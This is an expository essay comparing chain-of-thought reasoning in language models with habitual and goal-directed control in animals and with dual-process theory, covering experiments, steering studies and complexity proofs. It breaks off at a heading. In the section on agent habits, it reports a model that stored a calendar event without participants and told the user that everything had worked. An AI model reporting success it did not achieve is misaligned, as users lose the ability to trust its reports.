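# Chain-of-thought reasoning in language models as deliberative control

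## Goal-directed action, habit and written reasoning

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a large language model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. For an arithmetic problem, it writes partial results. For a practical decision, it often lists the options, describes what each would lead to, and picks one. This looks like deliberation, but it is an open question whether the model picks an option because of the consequences it has written down, or whether training has already fixed the response and the written steps make little difference to it.

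Psychologists have long distinguished between goal-directed and habitual control in animals and people. Goal-directed control means choosing an action based on its expected outcome and what that outcome is worth now. Under habitual control, past training determines the response, even if the outcome's worth has since changed. Drummond and Niv (2024) give an everyday example in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*. Someone who has just moved house can plan a new route home from work, but may still turn towards the old address while chatting to a friend or listening to the radio. They may make the turn skilfully, at the right junction and in the right lane, without taking into account that home is now somewhere else.

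Before the move, an observer could not have told whether the driver was acting from habit or pursuing a goal, since both led to the same house. The two produce different behaviour only when something changes, so the classic experiments change one thing and check whether behaviour adjusts.

### Devalued food and idle levers

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the food earned with the lever, and a control group an aversion to the other food. Experimenters usually create such an aversion by letting the animal eat the food and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. When the rats could press the lever again, it no longer produced food. The rats averse to the earned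 food pressed less than the control rats.

The test has to be run without food, which psychologists call testing in extinction. If the spoiled food had appeared after each press, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing brings something nasty. Without food, a rat can single out the lever only by combining two things it learned separately: that the lever produces this food, and that this food is now bad. The control group had been just as ill, so general sickness or caution cannot explain the difference, and Adams and Dickinson confirmed in later tests that the two aversions were about equally strong. The procedure is called outcome devaluation.

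In a 1982 follow-up, Adams found that rats lost this flexibility with enough repetition. As Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) recount in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, one group of rats earned food with 100 lever presses before the food was devalued, and another with 500. Afterwards, the first group pressed less, but the second pressed just as much as rats whose food was still good, so their pressing no longer depended on the food's value.

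Having a choice during training also seems to keep actions sensitive to the value of their outcomes. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods side by side stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Klossek and colleagues found something similar in 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to start clips from two cartoons. The experimenters then showed one cartoon repeatedly until the children tired of it. Children who had trained with both butterflies on the screen now preferred the one that led to the other cartoon. Children who had trained with one butterfly at a time did not, although they had earned about as many clips of each kind. A language model's training contains an enormous amount of repetition and an enormous number of alternatives, so the animal results give no simple prediction about whether its behavior should be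 habitual or goal-directed.

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth. The companion test, contingency degradation, keeps that value the same but changes whether the action affects the outcome. *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2012) reports both tests on the same rats. The rats pressed a lever for sugar solution until they had earned either 120 deliveries (moderate training) or 360 (overtraining). In the devaluation test, half the rats first ate their fill of the sugar and half filled up on ordinary chow. Only the moderately trained rats pressed less when they were full of sugar. After some retraining, sugar arrived every ten seconds without a press, and each press delayed it by ten seconds. Moderately trained rats pressed less than partner rats that received sugar at the same moments but whose presses had no effect, while overtrained rats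 did not.

### Planning and stored values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, recast the distinction as two methods of calculation from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from reward. Both methods give every action a value, written Q(s, a), which is the reward to expect from taking action a in situation s, but they differ in how they calculate it.

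Model-based control works the number out at the moment of choice from a model of the task. ("Model" here means a representation of what leads to what, and has nothing to do with language models.)

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and V(s′) is the value of s′. The sum covers every situation that might follow. If the task ends at s′, V(s′) is the present worth of the outcome there. If the task continues, V(s′) is the value of the best action available at s′, calculated with the same formula, so the calculation branches forward through possible futures, much as a chess player's does.

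Model-free control skips all of this and looks up a stored number. It learns that number by trial and error, with a small correction after each action. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the standard rule, which without its discount for delayed rewards reads:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the stored value of the best next action (zero if the task is over), and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the learner expected from the stored number.

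A rat can press a lever, which yields a food pellet 80% of the time, or pull a chain, which yields sugar water 50% of the time. Each reward is worth 1. After long training, both methods value the lever at 0.8 and the chain at 0.5, and the rat presses the lever. The pellets then make the rat ill while it is away from the lever, and their worth drops to 0. The model-based value of the lever becomes 0.8 × 0 = 0, so the rat switches to the chain at the first opportunity. The model-free value is still 0.8, because the rat has not pressed the lever since the pellets lost their worth. Even if the experimenter keeps delivering the worthless pellets, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the stored value only gradually, through 0.72, 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52 to 0.47, so it takes five presses for the lever's value to fall below the chain's. Drummond and Niv explain that a stored value cannot adjust any faster because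 it holds no record of which outcome made it high.

Using stored values takes little computation, whereas searching through possible futures takes time and memory, and errors build up with each step. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain estimates how uncertain each method is and relies on the more certain one. Early in training that is usually the planner, which makes better use of limited experience. Later it can be the stored value, especially for actions several steps away from the reward. Their simulations reproduced both the effect of overtraining and the protection against it from having a choice between two actions for two outcomes. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) instead describe a trade-off between reward and effort, in which planning takes over when the extra reward it brings justifies the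 extra effort.

Researchers dispute how well the two formulas fit the older distinction. Dezfouli and Balleine object that a model-free learner should have stopped pressing once presses delayed the sugar, but their overtrained rats kept pressing. O’Reilly, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum...*, point out that a model-free system can also behave in a goal-directed way if its inputs include the current goal. The second objection matters a good deal for language models because a user's request usually states the goal. A model could in principle have learned a suitable response for each kind of stated goal, and so change its behaviour when the goal changes, without working out any consequences.

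### Defining a habit by what it lacks

In both rat tests, researchers call behaviour a "habit" when an animal fails to show that it is goal-directed. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, regard this as a serious weakness. An animal might keep pressing the lever because it is confused, has forgotten which food the lever produces, or fails to connect what it believes with what it wants. In each case a goal-directed system is working badly, but the test result looks the same as a habit.

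Researchers infer a habit when they find no difference between two groups, but small animal studies often miss real differences. Relying on group averages can also lead researchers to miss habits. *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* (Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which about a third of the human participants responded less for a devalued food and the other two thirds hardly changed. The average still showed a significant effect, so researchers using the standard analysis would have classified the whole group as goal-directed.

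Similarly, a language model that keeps choosing an option after a prompt has made its outcome worthless may be responding from habit, or it may have misread the prompt.

One solution is to define habit positively. In an account that Watson and colleagues attribute to Miller, habits come from repetition alone. The more often a person does something in a given situation, the more likely they are to do it there again, whether or not it was ever rewarded. Planning and stored values then both count as goal-directed, since both depend on reward, and habit is a separate process that stores no values. Watson and colleagues noted that this account lacked direct experimental evidence.

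Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people made a response independently of how much it was worth. More frequent choices in training produced stronger habits at test. These frequency-based habits showed little relation to value-based measures of habit, which suggests that the word "habit" refers to at least two things.

### How a language model comes to write its reasoning

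A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In each run, called a forward pass, the network converts the tokens into lists of numbers and sends them through a fixed series of layers, which combine information from different places in the text. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text, so an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 forward passes.

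The network's predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network predicts the next token in a vast collection of text, and training adjusts the weights slightly after each error to improve the prediction. The weights don't change in ordinary use, so anything a model learns during a conversation comes from the text it is processing.

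A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. To multiply 17 by 24, a model might produce "408" straight away, or it might write that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. In the second case, the tokens "340" and "68" are part of the input when the model produces the answer. Written steps can affect a conclusion because each later forward pass can use them. A forward pass may not use them, however, since the network might have had enough information to produce "408" without the working.

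Pretrained models can produce such steps because their training text contains many worked solutions. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a chain of thought before answering. The simplest version of this training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or coding tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, each with its own chain of thought, and the program marks each final answer right or wrong. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.

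Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. One common scheme subtracts this average from each attempt's score, so every token in a successful attempt gets a push of +0.75 and every token in a failed attempt gets a push of −0.25. Within a successful attempt, a step that helped produce the answer gets the same credit as a step that did nothing. Over many problems, this favours steps that help, since chains containing them succeed more often. But the procedure doesn't check whether the text describes how the model reached its answer, and useless steps can survive if they do no harm.

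The two stages of training resemble the two accounts of habit to some degree. Pretraining strengthens whatever tends to follow a given text, without reward, which is close to the idea of habit as repetition. Reinforcement learning strengthens what has been rewarded, as model-free learning does, although a language model need not store an explicit value for each action. The tendency to write out reasoning also comes from this training, so in that sense it is a habit. Reasoning produced by habit can still affect the answer. Kool and colleagues give the example of a commuter who checks the traffic report every evening out of habit and then uses it to plan a route.

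### Two things "habit" can mean in a language model

A language model can persist in a habit because of its weights or because of the conversation so far. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) show both in *Experience Rot*. They gave six language models access to small calendar, task and mail services and changed one detail of a service without announcing it.

Some of the models' errors came from defaults they already had. In one setting, the documentation did not explain how the calendar numbered the months. Models with no earlier experience of the service succeeded in every run when January was month 1, but in only 40% of runs when January was month 0. The models had not learned to count from one during the conversation, so this default came from training.

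Other errors came from experience a few messages earlier. In one test, a model scheduled an event and entered the participants in a field called "attendees", which the service then renamed "guests". For the next event, the model received an updated tool description that listed "guests", but it often still wrote "attendees". The service accepted the request and stored an event with no participants, and the model told the user that everything had worked. Across all changes shown in the tool description, models with out-of-date experience succeeded in 49% of runs, while models new to the task nearly always succeeded and models whose earlier task had used the current version succeeded in 100% of runs.

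These visible changes are the most informative cases, because "guests" was displayed to the model, which had what it needed to act correctly but still repeated its old action. In other conditions, a number changed its meaning without any sign in the tool description or the documentation, so trusting past experience was a reasonable mistake. In the terms of the rat experiments, the visible change is closer to a changed contingency than to devaluation, since the user still wanted the participants in the calendar but the old action no longer put them there. Xu and colleagues note the resemblance to human fixation on familiar methods but do not claim that the mechanism is the same.

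Models differ in how readily they fall into such routines. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave models several groups of interchangeable tools and silently changed which group worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to commit early to one group and stay with it, whether or not it still worked. GPT-5.5 kept to a single fixed routine in only 9% of the periods after a possible change, and it usually kept calling the reliable group, though often alongside other groups. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small models that persist even after an error, repeating a tool call that has just failed. The text of the failed call remains in the conversation and makes the model more likely to repeat it, and an instruction not to repeat the call does not help.

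Starting a new conversation erases a routine of the second kind but not one of the first. The second kind can also form after a single success, whereas Adams's rats needed hundreds of rewarded presses. Researchers who find "habitual" behaviour in a language model therefore have to establish which kind it is.

### Four conditions for deliberative control

Balleine and Dezfouli count an action as goal-directed when it is sensitive both to the value of its consequences and to its causal relationship with them. These are the first two of the four conditions below, and the other two concern deliberation.

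1. **Choice follows the outcome's current worth.** If an outcome loses its value, the model stops choosing the action that produces it, without further training.
2. **Choice follows what actions now lead to.** If an action stops producing an outcome, or a different action starts to, the model's choice changes to match.
3. **Weighing options affects the choice.** The comparison of possible actions makes a difference to which one the model picks.
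4. **The model deliberates when deliberation is worth its cost.** It spends more effort where thinking ahead is likely to improve the result, and less where a quick response would do as well.

A model could meet the first two conditions without deliberating if training had supplied a suitable response to every goal and situation it was likely to encounter. The third condition rules out that possibility, and it is where the written steps matter most. A chain of thought that compares three options in detail fails this condition if the model would have picked the same option whatever the comparison contained. A model might also weigh the options inside the network without writing any of it down, so the text can fail the condition even if the model meets it.

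The fourth requirement is the weakest. A model that writes two thousand words to add two and two wastes effort, but it may still deliberate on harder problems. Failing this requirement is evidence that the model regulates its deliberation poorly, but weaker evidence that it doesn't deliberate.

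## The comparison with System 1 and System 2

Writers on reasoning models usually borrow another pair of terms from psychology. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless thinking, and System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful thinking. In this comparison, a language model that answers directly uses System 1, and a reasoning model that writes a chain of thought uses System 2. *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes general models such as GPT-4o as relying on quick, heuristic decisions, and credits OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 with the step-by-step analysis of System 2. The comparison has also influenced engineering. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) cites dozens of studies that use theories of two kinds of thinking to guide improvements to AI.

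### Where the two systems come from

The terms System 1 and System 2 come from dual-process theories in psychology. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) traces these theories to Wason and Evans's experiments with logic puzzles in the 1970s. Subjects failed to apply logical rules they could state when asked, and the reasons they gave for their choices were often not the real ones. Stanovich and West later introduced the names System 1 and System 2, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them famous.

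Theorists have attributed many properties to the two kinds of thinking, and *Dual Process Theory* lists more than twenty for each. *Cognition from life* explains that in 2013 Evans and Stanovich separated a few defining properties from the rest. They defined Type 1 processes as those that run on their own and do not need working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Type 2 processes need working memory and allow hypothetical thinking, in which a person imagines a situation different from the present one.

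Writers can classify the same model in opposite ways because they have many properties to choose from. Li and colleagues look for step-by-step analysis, so they class a one-word reply from GPT-4o as System 1. Roitman looks for sequential output, and classes all language models as System 2 because they write one token after another. Roitman keeps "System 1" for models that produce a decision in one or a few forward passes. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) uses "System 2 Thinking" as an umbrella term for any extra computation a model does when answering, but describes the human version as much richer.

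### The bat and the ball

The best-known example comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. The correct answer comes from two equations:

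bat = ball + 1.00

bat + ball = 1.10

Putting the first into the second gives 2 × ball + 1.00 = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, show how a language model could arrive at either answer to the bat-and-ball problem. In the quick version, it continues the question with "10 cents", perhaps because simple price problems often call for subtraction. In the slow version, it writes that it will go step by step and sets out the two equations before answering. The equations are then part of its input, which makes "5 cents" a much more likely continuation. The model predicts the next token in the same way in both versions.

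Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave puzzles like this to OpenAI models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, all now several generations old. The original test was probably in the models' training data, so the researchers wrote 150 new puzzles. Fifty resembled the bat and ball, and 50 concerned quantities that double every day. The other 50 concerned rates of work, such as how long 4 people need to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people need 7 hours to tailor 7. The researchers counted an error as "intuitive" if it was the one the puzzle was designed to provoke.

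| Who answered | Correct | Intuitive but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 95% | 0% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4, told to answer briefly without explaining | 88% | 10% |

GPT-3 wrote out no reasoning unprompted. When told to use algebra, it always did, and it gave the intuitive wrong answer much less often, but much of the algebra was poor and its other errors rose from 15% to 43%. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning for about 85% of the puzzles unprompted, yet it still solved most of them when the researchers suppressed that reasoning. Suppressing the reasoning made no significant difference for the older ChatGPT-3.5, which got 59% right.

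A model can also get these puzzles right without working them out, by learning a shortcut from examples. In another experiment, Hagendorff and colleagues put solved puzzles of the same type in GPT-3's prompt. After two examples, its score on the work-rate puzzles rose from 2% to 92%, since it only had to repeat the duration in the question. The bat-and-ball puzzles took 30 examples to go from 0% to about 78%. They can also be solved with a shortcut, by subtracting the price difference from the total and halving the result.

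A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of deliberation. *Emotion Beyond Bias* notes that, in recent versions of dual-process theory, people can also reach a sound logical answer automatically. Hagendorff and colleagues thought the training data probably contained enough similar puzzles for the ChatGPT models to answer them directly. They found this explanation less convincing for a second, more varied set of questions, each containing a hidden false assumption. For example, one question was how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. GPT-4 responded correctly to 88% of these questions, compared with 26% for people, and the ChatGPT models mostly did so without written reasoning.

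### Making a model intuitive or analytical

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) worked with two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They trained one copy of each to prefer intuitive answers and another to prefer analytical ones. The training set had 2,000 questions, each with both kinds of answer, most of them written by GPT-4o.

On a set of addition and subtraction problems, the analytical Llama scored 89.9%, the original 82.5% and the intuitive one 80.8%. On a set of commonsense questions the order was reversed, with 60.9% for the analytical version, 67.6% for the original and 68.2% for the intuitive one. But with a second training method, the two trained versions scored almost the same on the commonsense questions, at 67.4% and 67.7%.

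Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven models on mixtures of the two kinds of answer, and accuracy changed steadily with the proportions. This looks more like a single adjustable tendency than a switch between two systems. The training data also contrasted two styles more than two amounts of thinking, because the researchers had made the answers equally long, at about 83 tokens. One question is whether it is hard to move away from the first travel deal you see, and the intuitive answer is a paragraph in which the speaker admits to comparing everything with that first deal. The "System 1" models learned to write like someone who trusts first impressions, but they did not necessarily compute their answers differently.

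Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, instead varied the amount of reasoning, using the setting that developers now offer. They tested a large and a small model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, working as agents that operate a web browser by reading the screen and clicking. Accuracy at counting letters in words rose from 80.3% with reasoning off to 99.3% with reasoning set to high, which the researchers took as a sign that the setting was a fair stand-in for System 2.

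In the main experiment, 3,600 agents each bought six groceries for a dinner with friends, choosing between two products for each. A third saw a plain shop. For another third, the shop had already selected one product in each pair, and for the rest, it labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. Psychologists call such cues nudges. In dual-process terms, people keep a preselected option automatically, whereas a satisfaction label works only if they think about it. More reasoning should therefore weaken the first nudge and strengthen the second.

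Reasoning slightly reduced the effect of preselecting a product and slightly increased the effect of labelling one. In the plain shop, the design ensured that agents chose the target product about half the time. They kept a preselected product 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with it. They chose the labelled product 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it.

These averages hide large differences between models. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning cut acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, so the nudge no longer had any effect. That 36-point fall lowers the six-model average by 6 points, so this model alone could account for most of the overall drop. Reasoning increased label-following most in smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, where it rose from 91% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed the label even without reasoning, so reasoning could not increase its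 rate.

Following the label is also not clearly a weakness. The agents had to pick the products they preferred, and other customers' satisfaction is a reason to prefer a product. An agent that gives it more weight after reasoning may be making better use of the information on the page. Halimeh and colleagues claim only that the models' behaviour follows the dual-process pattern, not that the models contain two systems.

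### How well the features match

System 2 is slow, and so is a chain of thought, but a chain of thought is slow only because it is long. Each forward pass takes about the same amount of computation whatever the text is about, so a model reciting a poem would be just as slow as one solving an equation in the same number of tokens. Slowness is therefore weak evidence about what kind of process produced the text.

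It is harder to find a counterpart to mental effort in language models. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* explains that psychologists call people "cognitive misers" because they tend to avoid demanding thought. A longer chain takes more of the operator's time and money, but that does not make it unpleasant for the model. *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) nevertheless likens the collapse in reasoning models' performance on very complex problems to people disengaging from a task that demands too much of them. The collapse alone does not establish the parallel, since a model that lacked the ability to solve the problems, or had learned to stop at a certain length, would fail in the same way. Another difference, according to Halimeh and colleagues, is that people shift between quick and careful thinking as the situation demands, whereas a model's training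 and settings largely determine how much it reasons.

The comparison fits best for working memory. Hagendorff and colleagues compare the text a model has written to the notepad on which a person does sums, because both make earlier results available for later steps. Leibo and colleagues use the same idea to explain why people deliberate badly while rehearsing a string of digits. On their account, the digits keep interrupting the chain of steps but leave short, practised responses intact. The match is incomplete because Evans and Stanovich hold that Type 1 processes do not require working memory, whereas even a language model's direct answer depends on the text so far, since every forward pass takes that text as input. A reasoning model differs in that it adds its own intermediate steps to the text.

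Both kinds of thinking can follow rules. According to *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry*, Type 1 processing can follow rules that long practice has made implicit. Leibo and colleagues give the example of someone who learns that if it is raining the ground is wet, and that it is raining. With enough practice at such problems, concluding that the ground is wet becomes a habit, though it is still a valid deduction. Similarly, GPT-3 could learn from examples a rule for pricing the ball in the bat-and-ball problem and apply it without writing out any steps.

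Psychologists also expect System 2 to notice a wrong first response and override it. Chains of thought often seem to do this, and Li and colleagues list "Wait", "Hold on" and "Alternatively" among the checking steps of o1 and o3. But a model can write "Wait" without having detected a mistake. The developers of Marco-o1, another reasoning model, built long chains of thought by searching over possible steps, and at every point in the search they added a sentence suggesting that the model might have made mistakes. The written solution to the bat-and-ball problem never mentions "10 cents", so it contains no first answer to override. Leibo and colleagues suggest a looser equivalent. If the network gives substantial probability both to "10 cents" and to the start of the equations, the split resembles the conflict people often sense even when they go on to give the wrong answer.

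### What the second system would be

*Dual processes, dual virtues* recounts that theorists at first assigned the two types of human thinking to distinct systems because they seemed so different. A standard language model, by contrast, uses the same network and weights to produce the intuitive but wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, "10 cents", as it does to write out the equations and reach the correct answer, "5 cents". *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, Anthropic's 2025 announcement of a model with an optional thinking mode, presents the use of one model for both as a deliberate choice, since humans also use "a single brain for both quick responses and deep reflection".

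Researchers have also built versions with two networks. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested a design in which two models exchange internal signals instead of text. Training both models together worked best, but a single network with the same budget of extra internal steps came close and sometimes did as well. The paper concludes that designs of this kind do not yet create the conditions for System 2-like computation.

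If there is no second network, the second system might be a set of abilities that reasoning training adds to the first. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by comparing each of nine reasoning models with the base model it was trained from. Training might have added new kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach, or it might have taught the model when to use steps it could already produce.

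The researchers first recorded each reasoning model's activations, the numbers inside the network, as it wrote its solutions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into recurring components, to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step. They then found a direction for each kind. Adding that direction to the base model's activations, a technique called steering, made the base model more likely to produce that kind of step.

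Finally, they ran the two models together. The base model wrote the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the autoencoder identified the kind of step the reasoning model was taking, and the researchers steered the base model in that direction. They measured how much of the difference in accuracy this hybrid made up:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

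On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. The hybrid therefore closed 26.0 points of the 27.7-point gap between the base and reasoning models, or 94%. Across three mathematics tests and the four models whose developers had used only reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average, although the researchers steered about 5 to 12% of the tokens. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this recovery to between 20 and 28% in the two models they checked, and replacing the steering directions with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

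The hybrid did much worse with four distilled models, which developers had trained to imitate the solutions of a stronger model, recovering only 11% on average. It recovered about 20% for QwQ-32B, which had learned first from demonstrations and then by reinforcement. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while distillation changes the steps themselves. They accept that the low figures could also mean their method failed to find the right directions. All the tests were in mathematics, and the base model could not have done as well alone, because the hybrid relied on the reasoning model for the timing.

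For models trained purely by reinforcement, the most likely candidate for a second system is a learned policy for when to check, backtrack or calculate. Leibo and colleagues reach a similar view from theory, describing deliberation as a learned habit of thought that helps to choose between competing answers.

### Slow thinking is not always goal-directed

AI researchers often equate System 1 with habitual control and System 2 with goal-directed control. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) cites Daw and colleagues' work on planning and stored values as the source of dual-system theory. Ziabari and colleagues cite the same work for this purpose, along with research on goal-directed action in animals. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) more cautiously calls model-free learning "reminiscent" of System 1 and planning "reminiscent"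 of System 2.

The devaluation experiments show why the distinction between goal-directed and habitual control cannot be the same as the one between System 2 and System 1. Moderately trained rats passed the test for goal-directed control without reasoning in words, but the usual lists describe System 2 as uniquely human and linked to language.

Long division, which Roitman gives as an example of System 2, shows that the reverse is possible. It is slow, takes effort and working memory, and follows explicit rules. But a pupil does each step because it comes next in the procedure, without comparing the outcomes of different actions. A language model could make choices the same way. For example, a shopping agent's choice would still be a habit if it wrote a long comparison of price and quality before every purchase but always chose the same brand of noodles, even after the user had said that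 those noodles made them ill.

A quick answer can also follow a goal. If the user mentions the illness and the model replies only "rice", its choice has changed with the current value of the outcome. The model has then met the first of the four conditions for deliberative control without writing a chain of thought. However, a ready-made response learned in training would look the same.

Model-free reinforcement learning, which psychologists associate with habit, can even produce slow reasoning. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* treats a thought as an action that changes the learner's own state instead of the world. A model can then learn to produce such thoughts from reward alone if it starts with suitable abilities, which pretraining can supply.

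## What intermediate steps make possible in theory

Reward can teach a model to write out steps only if the steps improve its answers. Computer scientists have proved that written steps let transformers, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, solve some problems that they could not solve in a single forward pass. The proofs assume a standard conjecture about computation.

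### A fixed number of layers

A transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once, one layer at a time. Each layer computes new values for a token from the previous layer's output for that token and earlier ones. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations can build on one another before the network predicts the next token. A longer text adds parallel calculations within each layer without raising this limit.

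This does little harm when a problem splits into independent parts, as in checking whether a document contains a misspelt word, but it matters when each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose a row of five letters starts as A B C D E, and a list of instructions rearranges it. The instruction "2 3 1 4 5" moves the letter now in second place to first, the one in third to second, and the one in first to third, and leaves the last two where they are.

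| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
| 1 5 3 2 4 | B E A C D |
| 3 1 2 5 4 | A B E D C |

If a model writes down the row after every instruction, each new row depends only on the previous row and one instruction, so a list of 1,000 instructions becomes 1,000 easy steps. A model that answers immediately has to process the whole list within its layers.

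Any two neighbouring instructions can merge into one, so a network could save steps by merging all the neighbouring pairs at once, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, while the number of layers stays the same. A network could handle lists of any length only with a method that always takes the same number of rounds. Such a method exists for rearranging four objects, but theorists widely conjecture that none exists for five.

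In complexity theory terms, the conjecture is that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. In NC¹, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as it does in the merging shortcut.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this conjecture in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* to separate transformers that write steps from those that don't. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers directly, so it cannot compose arbitrarily long lists of five-object rearrangements. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. In the proof, each step simulates one gate. The network retrieves the gate's two inputs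 from earlier in the text, computes the output and writes it as a token. That token then enters the network at the bottom layer and passes through all the layers.

The proof builds the circuit's wiring into how the model represents positions in the text, and it allows a different model for each input length. It therefore shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them.

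Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on the rearrangement task to see what solutions training finds. Models that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one number out of five. The researchers also trained some models to predict the correct intermediate row at each point in the input, without letting them write the rows down. These models had the same information as the ones that wrote steps, but only the ones that wrote steps solved the task well. Shallow models could add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 7, a task that a network can do in parallel, for lists of reasonable length without writing anything.

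### How many steps it takes

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how a transformer's computational power depends on the number of steps it writes for an input of length n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and no known problem where the steps help |
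| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including the rearrangement task |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and keeps only a limited record of what it has seen, such as the current order of five letters. The positive results in the last two rows assume a slightly idealised transformer. Its attention, the mechanism that fetches information from earlier tokens, must spread evenly over the tokens it selects and give no weight to the rest. The network also needs a small change to how each layer rescales its input. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a polynomial number of forward passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical.

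A very short chain adds little because a network could evaluate every possible version of it in parallel. If each step is one of two tokens, ten steps allow only 1,024 chains, but 1,000 steps allow far too many to evaluate this way.

These proofs concern the best possible transformer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a limit on what any particular transformer can do without the contents of its chain, regardless of its training. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a fixed-depth circuit can reach on that task. If an experimenter replaces a finished chain with text that does not depend on it, the model has only a fixed number of forward passes left to find the answer, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling.

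They tested this with a version of the rearrangement task that has 60 possible answers. For long lists, the ceiling on accuracy without intermediate results is close to 1 in 60, or 1.7%, the same as guessing. This ceiling must also depend on the conjecture, since circuits of slowly growing depth can solve the task. Small transformers that wrote out each intermediate result were right every time on lists of up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced the chains with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Among models that had to answer without a chain, those with 2 layers could follow about the first 8 items of a list, those with 4 layers about 30, and those with 8 layers about 110.

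Most everyday choices, such as picking among three brands of noodles, don't require written steps, because a network can do the model-based calculation for a few options and their immediate consequences largely in parallel. A model may need written steps to plan many moves ahead, because the value of each move then depends on the values of later ones.

### Dots in place of words

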